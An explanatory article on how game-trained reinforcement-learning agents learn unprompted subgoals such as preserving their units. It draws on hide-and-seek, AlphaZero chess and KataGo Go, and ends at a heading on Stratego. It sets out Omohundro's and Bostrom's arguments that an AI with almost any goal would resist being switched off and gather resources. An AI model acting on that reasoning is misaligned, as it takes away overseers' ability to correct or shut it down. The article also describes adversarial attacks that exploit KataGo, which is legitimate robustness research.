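# Self-preservation and force preservation as learned means to winning in game-trained AI agents

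## What an unprompted instrumental subgoal is, and how one can be learned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and from time to time receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Strategy games suit this method well because the rules determine the winner and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games including backgammon, Go, StarCraft and Dota.

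Many such agents protect their pieces, armies or resources although nobody told them to. The usual explanation is that protecting them helps the agent win. That is probably right in many cases, but whether it is depends on how the designers set up the reward and where the agent first learned its moves. People who retell the examples often leave those details out. The details matter especially to people who study AI risk, because there is an old argument in their field that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

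### The hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes a much-cited example in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a play area with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent can move, grab and drag an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

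A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. At each step after that, the hiders get +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. There are no other rewards or penalties, and none of these concerns boxes or ramps.

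At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had started pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a shelter. After another 75 million games, the seekers were dragging ramps up to the shelter and jumping in. Within about 10 million more games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase, lock them there, and build their shelter somewhere else.

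Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. The hiders then began locking every box before they built. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, admitted in its post on the project that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

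Writers on AI risk cite this as a case of an instrumental goal. Locking a ramp earns a hider nothing at the time, since the preparation phase carries no reward. The benefit comes later, when a seeker cannot use the ramp to climb in. The hiders learned to take control of every useful object on the map from a reward that depends only on who can see whom. Nobody can die in hide-and-seek, so the example is not direct evidence about keeping units alive, but it is a clearer example of instrumental goals in general.

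### The terms, and three conditions for "unprompted"

A policy is the rule an agent has learned for choosing an action, or the probability of each possible action, in any situation. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward the agent can still expect from a situation. In the hide-and-seek project each was a neural network, and Baker and colleagues call the value function the critic.

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve what is rewarded, even though it is not itself rewarded. The relevant subgoals in strategy games mostly concern material, meaning the pieces, units, land or other countable resources a player holds. Force preservation is the habit of keeping one's units or pieces alive when one could sacrifice them.

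A win-only reward comes once, at the end, when the agent wins or loses. Many designers find this too infrequent, so they add rewards during play, such as one for each enemy unit destroyed, to speed up or steer learning. This is called reward shaping. One form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Most systems also use a discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Hide-and-seek gives points at every step once the seekers are free, so its reward is not win-only. But the ramps pose the same problem as a win-only game, because the useful action comes long before any reward.

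A subgoal is unprompted when the designers gave no reward for it, the agent had no human play to copy it from, and no programmer wrote it into the system as a rule.

Each condition rules out a common way for the behaviour to appear without the agent learning that it helps it win. If the reward includes a bonus for surviving units, an agent that keeps its units alive is collecting the bonus, so its behaviour is little evidence of an instrumental subgoal. If training began with behaviour cloning, in which the agent learns to predict and copy the moves of human players, it will protect its pieces about as much as people do, whether or not it ever learned that this helps. And if a programmer wrote a rule to retreat when badly damaged, the retreat reflects the programmer's knowledge, however well the rest of the system learned.

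The hide-and-seek agents meet all three criteria. They got no reward for touching objects. They had no human games to imitate, because they learned entirely by self-play, against copies of themselves. The designers gave them the ability to lock objects but no rule about what to lock or when.

The researchers also designed the environment, and its design affected what the agents learned. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own lock instead of a shared team lock, the agents could need drastically more experience. Randomness mattered too. When walls, team sizes and starting positions all varied from game to game, the agents went through six stages of strategy. Without walls, and with only one hider and one seeker, they went through two, and in the most regular setting the hiders simply ran away holding boxes as movable shields. So a subgoal can be unprompted and still depend a good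 deal on how someone designed the environment.

### Three things people call self-preservation

When someone reports that a game-playing agent "preserves itself", they may mean that it keeps its ordinary units alive, that it guards a piece whose loss ends the game, or that it acts to keep its own program running. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and many imprecise claims come from confusing them.

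Ordinary units are especially useful for studying how subgoals form. A player can lose a pawn, a tank or a squad of marines without the game ending, and sometimes should sacrifice one to win. An agent rewarded only for winning has to learn how much such a unit is worth, which changes with the position.

The king in chess is different, as are the general in Generals.io, an online game of land and armies, and the flag in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Losing any of these loses the game, so a win-only reward already covers protecting them. An agent that guards its king has learned the game's objective. Sheltering the king long before any threat appears is a grey area because it takes the same kind of foresight as saving a rook, but the agent is still protecting the objective itself.

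Training in hide-and-seek neither favoured nor discouraged keeping the program itself running. The agent can move, turn, and grab or lock objects. None of these actions affects the computer that runs it, and no training game depended on whether that computer stayed on.

Yet the founding argument is about this kind of self-preservation. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that unless built very carefully, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explained that a robot that is switched off or destroyed can't play chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure.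 Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that he found the logic so simple that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, but that adult audiences sometimes got angry about it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more cautiously. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation and resource acquisition. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

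Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a human-like urge, whereas people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons without any urge to do so. He also added limits that popular versions of the thesis tend to omit. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to care about any one running copy, and an agent among equally powerful rivals may find that grabbing more resources is not worthwhile. Later work has tried to make the thesis precise, partly through theorems on when the best policy tends to seek power. In philosophy, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory and finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has.

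A single strategy game is only a narrow test of Bostrom's thesis, because the thesis covers many goals and a game-trained agent has one. Omohundro and Bostrom both describe an agent that arrives at the subgoal by working out what would serve its goal. Omohundro requires at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably. The hide-and-seek agents, however, needed no such reasoning, because training can produce the same behaviour by arithmetic.

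### How a reward at the end reaches a move near the beginning

In a game with a win-only reward, the agent receives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and nothing before the game ends. If the discount factor is 1, the value of any situation is the agent's chance of winning from there.

Suppose the agent has three units and a final battle ahead. Its chance of winning that battle is 0.2 with one unit, 0.5 with two and 0.8 with three. Before the battle, it can fight or avoid a skirmish. If it fights, it loses one unit and gains nothing. The agent should avoid the skirmish, because fighting lowers its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, but the training algorithm has to learn this from wins and losses alone.

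It does so by comparing each estimate with what comes next. The usual quantity is the temporal-difference residual:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Here r is the reward received at this step, V is the value function and γ is the discount factor. δ is positive when things went better than estimated and negative when they went worse.

Learning starts at the end of the game, because the only reward arrives then. No situation follows the last battle, so δ is the result minus the estimate. If the untrained value function puts every situation at 0.5, δ is at first +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. Agents that enter the battle with three units win eight times out of ten, so upward corrections outnumber downward ones, and the estimate for three units rises until the corrections cancel out on average, at 0.8. In the same way, the estimate for one unit falls to 0.2, and the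 estimate for two units stays at 0.5.

The algorithm can now estimate the value before the skirmish from the values of the situations that follow it. Suppose the untrained agent fights half the time. The value just before the skirmish is then halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. Fighting leads to a situation worth 0.5, so its residual is −0.15. Avoiding the fight leads to one worth 0.8, so its residual is +0.15. The algorithm therefore makes fighting rarer and avoiding it more common. As the agent avoids the fight more often, the value before the skirmish rises towards 0.8, and the residual for fighting approaches −0.3. If the skirmish depends on an earlier choice, such as which road to take, the algorithm estimates the value of that choice from the value before the skirmish, so information moves back through the game one step at a time.

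By the end of this process, the agent keeps its units out of pointless fights. An observer could correctly predict its choices by assuming that it values a unit at 0.3 of a win, even though that figure appears nowhere in the reward.

The agent learns to fight if the skirmish still costs a unit but also weakens the enemy enough that two units win the last battle with a chance of 0.85. Fighting is then worth 0.85, against 0.8 for avoiding it, so the same reward and algorithm teach the agent to spend the unit. If the skirmish weakens the enemy only with a chance q, fighting is worth 0.85q + 0.5(1 − q), which exceeds 0.8 only when q is above about 0.86. An agent that declines to fight when q is 0.8 and accepts when q is 0.9 may look inconsistent, but both times it is choosing the option with the higher chance of winning.

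The discount factor also affects whether an agent should avoid the skirmish. Baker and colleagues used 0.998 per step, which makes a win 235 steps later worth slightly less than five-eighths of a win now. If avoiding the skirmish raised the agent's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 but delayed the end of the game by that long, the agent would do better to fight at once. How much an agent preserves its forces therefore depends partly on a setting that most designers choose for other reasons.

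Learning a subgoal this way takes many games, because each game ends only in a win or a loss and the algorithm has to detect a difference between two average win rates despite a lot of luck. As a rough guide, telling a win rate of 0.8 from one of 0.5 with a margin of two standard errors takes about 18 games of each kind, while telling 0.85 from 0.8 takes about 460. A subgoal that helps a lot will therefore show up early in training, and one that helps a little may need far more experience or never appear. Baker and colleagues attribute the enormous number of games their agents needed to a similar cause, that the reward is not directly aligned with the behaviour that eventually emerges.

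Ramp locking shows the whole chain at work. The first point a hider can earn arrives 96 steps into the game, and at a discount of 0.998 it is worth about 0.83 points at the first step. Staying hidden from then to the end is worth about 103 discounted points, and being in view throughout loses about as many. Locking a ramp in the first few seconds makes the first outcome more likely. The critic is meant to raise its estimate of future reward when the ramp is locked, so that the algorithm can strengthen the action before the game ends. Proximal Policy Optimization, the training algorithm, then shifts the policy slightly in that direction, with a cap on how far each update can go.

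In the main experiments, the critic could see the entire play area during training, including objects hidden from the agent. Baker and colleagues also tried restricting it to what the agent itself could see. With the same amount of computing, the seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders did not learn to lock the ramps away. They might have learned to do so with more training, since the restricted critic also slowed the seekers' progress to ramp use (89 million games against 77 million), so the result doesn't show that ramp defence requires a critic that sees everything. Agents trained with an eighth or a quarter of the usual amount of experience per update also failed to reach ramp defence in the games allotted to them. Both results fit the account above, on which a subgoal appears only if the estimates are good enough to link the final result to the earlier move that caused it.

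### Changing what winning requires

To test whether an agent preserves its units because that helps it win, we can change what winning requires and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the preservation is instrumental, it should fade when it stops helping, and the agent should sacrifice units when sacrifice wins. In the example above, this happens when the skirmish starts to weaken the enemy. The test is needed because an agent that preserves its units in order to win looks the same in play as one that never learned to attack properly, or one that values survival for its own sake because of a shaping bonus. Bostrom expected any capable agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learned more, while guarding its final goals against change.

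Baker and colleagues ran several experiments that amount to this test, though for other purposes. In one, they put food in the middle of the play area and gave the hiders extra reward for eating it, but only if no seeker could see any of the hiders. The hiders moved their forts to surround the food. In another version, the food vanished when a hider came close and reappeared somewhere else in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort big enough to enclose every place the food might appear. They learned this about three times faster when the sides were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and went back to building a small fort that protected only themselves. Presumably the larger fort had become too hard to build, or to discover, for the food to make it worthwhile.

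The most telling variant replaced hiding with a contest over food, in which the seekers' only aim was to collect it and the hiders' only aim was to stop them. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build an enormous fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. The agents placed boxes wherever doing so most increased their reward and had no fixed attachment to shelters, so what they built changed when the reward did.

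In each of these variants the agents learned under the new rules, so the experiments show that different rewards produce different subgoals. They do not show how an agent that had already learned one subgoal would behave if the rules then changed. Such an agent might adjust at once, or it might go on hoarding out of habit. Finding out would require changing the rules after training, which tests how flexible a behaviour has become rather than where it comes from.

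### Behaviour that preserves, and a goal of preserving

That difference affects what we can justifiably say about an agent that protects its forces. On a weak reading, "the agent has a subgoal of preserving its units" means only that its policy tends to keep units alive because training favoured whatever won. On a strong reading, the agent has a goal of keeping units alive somewhere in its network, which helps select its actions and which it would pursue by new means in situations it had never encountered.

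The weak reading is enough to explain the worked example. A table with one entry, "three units, useless skirmish: avoid", would produce perfect behavior there. Training would have produced that entry for instrumental reasons, but the table would contain no goal.

The value function estimates the chance of winning, so its output drops whenever a unit is lost to no purpose, but this does not make it a separate goal of preserving units. In hide-and-seek, it is not used after training. The agents act on the policy network alone, from their own observations and memory, so a hider deciding whether to lock a ramp does not use the value function's estimate. The policy network could still represent something like "deny the seekers the ramps" internally, but its design does not require this, and good play does not prove it.

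Some indirect evidence comes from moving the agents to other tasks. Baker and colleagues devised five tests in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of object, and compared hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch. One test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Although the hide-and-seek agents had played hundreds of millions of games in which shelter-building decided the outcome, they learned this task slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch and ended at the same level. They did somewhat better on three of the other tests. Agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek training, before any had learned to use boxes, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from the last stage. Baker and colleagues concluded that the skills were "entangled" with the situations in which the agents had learned them.

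A general goal of making shelters should have given the hiders a head start here. The lack of one isn't conclusive, because the researchers reset the last layer of each network before the new training began, and a cylinder that no seekers were after may not have triggered the behaviour. Within hide-and-seek itself, the agents generalised a little beyond what they had practised. When they were given three or four ramps instead of the two always supplied in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. That fits a robust habit as well as it fits a goal. The weak reading of the hide-and-seek result is well supported. The strong reading would need evidence that these experiments did not collect, either from inside the network or from agents whose rules changed after training.

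## Chess and Go: learning what pieces and points are worth

The hide-and-seek experiments left open whether anything like a subgoal exists inside the network, and they tested the effect of new rules only in a simple physical world. Researchers have studied both questions in chess with AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero is probably the cleanest case of a learned subgoal, because its designers gave it little beyond the rules of the game.

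### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number, v, that estimates how the game will end. The search then simulates continuations, 800 before each move in training, using the move probabilities to choose which lines to follow and v to judge the positions where they end. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely the program is to play it.

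The network starts with random settings, so the first games are close to random play. Each game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm samples positions from these games and adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities, p, towards π, the probabilities from the search. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. None of the three terms concerns pieces. The chess version trained for about nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

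AlphaZero's value estimate learns directly from the final result, whereas each estimate in the previous section's worked example learned from the next one. If the side with an extra rook usually wins, positions with an extra rook are mostly labeled +1, and v rises for them. The search then uses v to judge the moves that lead to a position. A line that loses a rook for nothing ends in a position with a low v, so the search spends its time on other lines. AlphaZero needs its value estimates for every move it plays, even after training, when the hide-and-seek agents no longer used their value function.

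Silver and colleagues list all the game knowledge they built into AlphaZero: the rules, an input and output shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much random exploration to add), and a maximum game length, after which a game counted as a draw. The input shows where each type of piece stands but not what a piece is worth. AlphaZero had no human games to copy and no rule about saving pieces, so whatever it learned about protecting them was unprompted.

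### What a rook is worth

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked out the corresponding values from AlphaZero's own games for ordinary chess and nine variants, training a new network from scratch for each.

For each set of rules they generated 10,000 games at one second per move. They then tried to predict the result from the piece counts alone, with this formula:

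predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁·pawns + w₂·knights + w₃·bishops + w₄·rooks + w₅·queens)

Here "rooks" means the number of rooks the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and likewise for the other pieces. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, to match the scale from loss to win. The fitted weights are those that minimize the squared prediction error. The table shows each weight divided by the weight for a pawn, so its values are in pawns.

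| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawns move only one square at a time | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
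| Pawns may step backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns may move two squares from the second or third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the textbook ones, although nobody gave those to AlphaZero. Learning such values doesn't require a large neural network. Beal and Smith (1997) used temporal-difference learning, the method in the worked example, to learn piece values for a conventional chess program, and the learned values performed at least as well as those in elementary chess books.

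When pawns may step sideways, a rook's value falls from 5.63 pawns to 2.99, although the rook moves exactly as before. Because values are measured in pawns, these figures can't show whether rooks became weaker or pawns became stronger, but presumably most of the change is in the pawns. Either way, the change affects which pieces the agent should protect. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material in ordinary chess, but gains about 0.2 with sideways pawns. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero often made such exchanges in this variant. The same algorithm with the same reward therefore produced an agent that readily gave up pieces it should have kept under the ordinary rules.

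Most of the variants change what the pieces can do, but one changes what counts as a win. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check and has no legal move. When stalemate instead counts as a win for the other side, the rook falls to 4.76 pawns and the queen to 8.96. A likely reason is that a single extra pawn now wins endgames that used to be drawn, which makes a pawn worth more relative to the other pieces. The shift is modest, and Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who worked on the study, judged that the new rule had little effect on most of the game.

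Tomašev and colleagues warned against treating their figures as a gold standard, since they come from fast games between copies of one program. Each variant also had its own network, so the comparison, like the one between hide-and-seek variants, doesn't show whether a trained network would adjust to new rules.

Because the formula uses tanh, an extra piece improves the predicted result less when a player is already further ahead. For illustration, if a pawn's weight were 0.1 before the division, one extra rook in an otherwise level position would give a predicted result of tanh(0.563), or about 0.51. A second extra rook would raise it to 0.81, adding only 0.30. An agent rewarded only for the result therefore has less reason to protect an extra piece the further ahead it is.

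In the chess variant that lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero did so in 52.5 per cent of games, usually to open a line or free a square. Of these captures, 86.9 per cent were of pawns, but about 1 per cent were of queens. Tomašev and colleagues describe most of the queen captures as unnecessary moves in positions that AlphaZero was already winning. Training used no discounting, so a slow win was worth as much as a quick one, and the queen no longer affected the result. With a general attachment to powerful pieces, AlphaZero would have kept its queen in these positions.

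### When the value of material appears in training

These piece values come from game results, so they measure what a rook was worth to AlphaZero as a player, which could differ from what its network computes. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined the network itself in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, each an update of the network on a batch of 4,096 positions, and studied copies saved during training.

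One of their methods uses almost the same formula as the study of the variants, but uses the differences in piece counts to predict v, the network's own estimate, rather than who won. They fitted the formula on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. After 128,000 training steps, the piece values had settled close to the conventional ones. So the network's estimates came to vary with material by roughly the amounts that game results justify.

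McGrath and colleagues also compared material with other features that chess players care about, using scores from Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. Material was the first feature to help predict the network's estimates, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed at about 32,000 steps. They concluded that the network learned the importance of material mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, within the first 3 per cent of training, and refined it afterwards. The network learned sensible opening moves slightly later, between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

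This order fits the earlier point that subgoals with large effects show up first, but material may appear early as much because it is easy to compute as because it is important. The network can count pieces almost directly from its input, while king safety takes much more computation.

Kramnik's impressions of the games agree with the measurements. McGrath and colleagues played saved copies of the network against each other and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing before showing him any of their other results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost games because it valued material crudely and went into bad exchanges, while the 32,000-step version judged material well and took advantage of those mistakes. By 64,000 steps, the network was making long-term sacrifices whose danger the 32,000-step version seemed to underestimate. So AlphaZero first learned to keep its pieces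 and later learned to sacrifice them well.

McGrath and colleagues used probes to test whether the network also represents material internally in a usable form. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal activity. Theirs were linear formulas that could use only a small part of that activity. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at each of many points in training, then measured how well it predicted the concept in positions it hadn't seen. As a control, they tried to predict the same concepts directly from the network's input.

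The probes could read the number of pieces on each side even before the network was trained, because the input already contains it. The difference between the two sides became predictable only after training, and more so in the deeper layers, which suggests that the network computes a fairly compact comparison of the two armies. In well-trained networks, the probes read Stockfish's more elaborate scores for material best from an early layer and much less well from later ones. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

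This is better evidence for the strong reading than anything from hide-and-seek because it comes from inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network has a goal of keeping pieces. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, or something closely correlated with it, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss a possible test, which is to alter the relevant internal activity and see what changes further on. However, the alteration may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, where its behaviour would show little about how it normally chooses moves. Even if the network does use its comparison of the two sides' pieces, it may use it only as evidence about who will win.

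### Giving pieces away to win

AlphaZero became famous among chess players for its sacrifices. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's post on the program's full evaluation, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote that AlphaZero seems to value material less than players normally do and gives it up early for gains that come much later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler counted seven pawn sacrifices in one win against Stockfish, according to chess24. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study in which four leading grandmasters tried to learn new ideas from AlphaZero's play, also found that it put less emphasis on material.

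That can be consistent with the piece values above, which are ordinary and even slightly high for the rook, because those values only compare pieces with pawns. An agent could rate a rook at 5.63 pawns and still give all material less weight than an attack on the king. The values are also averages over thousands of positions, so a rook can be worth more than five pawns on average but nothing in a position where giving it up forces checkmate.

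Sacrifices are probably the best evidence that AlphaZero protects its pieces for instrumental reasons. An agent that valued pieces for their own sake would give one up only to win more of them or to save others. AlphaZero should give up a pawn for a lasting attack whenever that improves the expected result, even with no prospect of getting the pawn back. This is like the agent that accepts losses in a skirmish when fighting raises its chance of winning. A sacrifice in chess has to improve the player's position, since there is no hidden information for it to reveal, as there is in Stratego.

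Poor players also give away material, so a sacrifice counts as evidence only if it tends to work. AlphaZero's sacrifices did not stop it from winning. In the 1,000-game match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2018, it won 155 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It also got stronger with training. In games that McGrath and colleagues started from sharp, tactical openings, the network trained for 64,000 steps won 82.3 per cent against the one trained for 32,000 and lost 4.1 per cent. These scores don't isolate the effect of the sacrifices, but they make it hard to argue that AlphaZero simply undervalued its pieces.

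Kramnik also noticed that, in games between the 64,000-step and 128,000-step versions, the more experienced network sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended against the attack, kept the extra material and won. Further training had therefore made it better at evaluating which attacks were worth a piece, rather than careless with material in general.

### Losing chess as a control

If keeping pieces is only a means to winning, an agent trained on a game with the opposite aim should not learn to keep them. One such game is suicide chess, also called losing chess, in which players must capture whenever they can and win by getting rid of all their pieces.

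In *Learning of Piece Values for Chess Variants*, Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) used reinforcement learning from self-play to learn piece values for suicide chess, crazyhouse and atomic chess. The learned values differed considerably from those of standard chess and surprised them in several respects. Programs generally played better with these values than with the ones earlier programs had used. If the learning method had a built-in bias towards hoarding material, we would expect to see it in every variant.

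The control is limited, however, because Droste and Fürnkranz decided in advance that their program would judge positions by the pieces and the squares they stand on. Training determined only the values, whereas AlphaZero also had to learn that material mattered. Getting rid of pieces is also very close to the objective of suicide chess, so learning to do it is partly just learning what the game rewards. A piece can still be useful in the game, for instance to force the opponent into a capture, and the values of such pieces are probably the more interesting result. A stricter control would train an AlphaZero-style network on suicide chess and probe it as McGrath and colleagues did.

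### A chess engine scored for advancing its king

The agents in the examples so far are all rewarded for the result of the game. Bostrom's thesis covers a much wider range of goals, and one small chess example uses a goal that has nothing to do with winning. It comes from a programmer who claimed a $100 prize, offered online, for a natural and reproducible case of instrumental convergence.

Some eight years earlier, he had modified Stockfish to score a position by how far its king had advanced up the board. He wanted to generate fake games that would make a notoriously bad opening, in which the king comes out at once, look brilliant. When the engine searched only a few moves ahead, it advanced the king immediately, as he wanted. When it searched further, it mostly attacked the other player first and advanced its king only late in the game, once the board was safer, which spoiled his fake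 games. He also reported that the engine no longer gave much weight to material, except for its queen, which he guessed it kept because such a powerful piece helped the king keep advancing.

The effect of search depth is informative because the goal stayed the same and only the look-ahead changed. A short search shows that a king move earns points now. A longer one also shows that the king will get stuck or come under attack a few moves later, and that removing the enemy's pieces first lets the king go further. The agent therefore keeps its queen and attacks, even though its goal includes neither.

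But Stockfish found the subgoal in this example by search, with nothing learned. It works out the consequences of its moves afresh in each position, so it is closer to the agent Omohundro described than to the hide-and-seek agents. AlphaZero is somewhere in between, because it searches but uses learned estimates to judge the positions it reaches.

The programmer also left checkmate as an infinitely large score, so the engine still had a direct reason to attack the enemy king and protect its own, whatever it gained by advancing. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a cleaner version would drop this score, because a captured king can't advance any further and the engine should discover the danger on its own. That version would be a much better test. The evidence is one programmer's recollection of an old project, and he said he was hazy on the details, though he did put a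 playable copy online.

### Points in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. At the end, each point that a player occupies or surrounds scores one, and the player with the higher total wins. A win by one counts as much as a win by fifty, so players don't need to maximise their score, though that may seem the natural goal.

People who followed the matches of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, often remarked that it gave up points once it was ahead. Its objective explains this well. Silver and colleagues (2017) note that AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, estimated and optimised the probability of winning. If one move wins 95 per cent of the time with an average lead of 12 points, and another wins 97 per cent of the time with an average lead of 3, such a program plays the second. It gives up nine points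 of average lead to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. If both moves win with near certainty, the objective favours neither, and the program may give up points without improving its chances. The same indifference let AlphaZero capture its own queen.

The original AlphaGo is a less clear case than AlphaGo Zero because it learned partly from human games, and strong human players also play safe when they are ahead. Still, the points it gave up show that a program with the single objective of winning can appear to value a subgoal differently depending on which games are examined. An observer who looked only at close games would conclude that the program wanted territory, but might conclude from games that were already decided that it was indifferent to territory.

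*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how the network in KataGo, a later self-play program, also learns to predict the final score difference and which player will own each point of the board at the end. A win or a loss is a coarse signal that depends entirely on these finer quantities. On a full-sized board, each game gives the network 361 ownership outcomes to learn from as well as the result. In tests, the network learned noticeably more efficiently with these extra predictions than without them.

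These are prediction targets, so they don't reward the network for saving territory. The network improves by correctly predicting who will own a corner, whichever side that is. But the designer chose what the network should focus on, so KataGo discovered less on its own than AlphaZero did.

KataGo also has a reputation for continuing to play for points when it is ahead, which users generally attribute to a small weight on the score in its choice of moves. In the example above, if each point of the lead counted for 0.1 percentage points of winning probability, the safer move would still score higher, at 97.3 against 96.2. If each point counted for 0.5, the move with the 12-point lead would score higher, at 101 against 98.5. Between two moves with equal chances of winning, any such weight favours the one with more points. So a small score term stops the program from giving away points needlessly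 but keeps most of its caution. It also makes points part of what the designer rewards, so a program that holds on to them for this reason is no longer showing an unprompted subgoal.

### Large groups that KataGo fails to save

KataGo is usually especially good at noticing when its stones are in danger, as one might expect from a program that learns to predict who will own each point. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to make it lose a very large group of stones because it doesn't defend them in time.

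The researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. The program gets KataGo to build a group that forms a ring around some other stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the group or avoid the trap, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the group and the game. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

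The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched up to ten million positions, or "visits", for each move. This suggests that the fault is in the estimates the search relies on. If the network wrongly values a doomed ring of stones as safe, a search that ends before the capture repeats that mistake across many positions. Losing these stones meant losing the game, but KataGo's estimates apparently did not reflect the danger. An agent that preserves its forces in this way protects only those that its value function registers as threatened.

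KataGo's developers added positions from the attacks to its training data, a defence known as adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 that used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attacker and another to the training data. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which led KataGo into a larger, more oblong ring. This attacker won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

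The defence helped but did not remove the weakness. These win rates are lower than those of the original attack against a network without adversarial training, and the study suggests that the extra training may narrow the range of attacks that work. The new attacks differed mainly in the shapes inside the ring, which matter little to correct play, and a human player can handle all of them easily.

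Such blind spots may also occur in other games. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports on a paper in the journal *Machine Learning* about a category of games in which the self-play method behind the Alpha programs fails. One of them is Nim, a simple game of removing matchsticks.

KataGo's repeated losses also suggest that it defends its groups more from habit than in pursuit of a goal. A player who understood that any surrounded group can die would routinely check the ring, whatever its shape. KataGo seems instead to have learned to recognise danger in the kinds of position it has met. It defends most groups very well because self-play gave it millions of examples of them, but the copies of itself it played against seldom had reason to build a ring and attack it.

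## Stratego: trading pieces against hidden information

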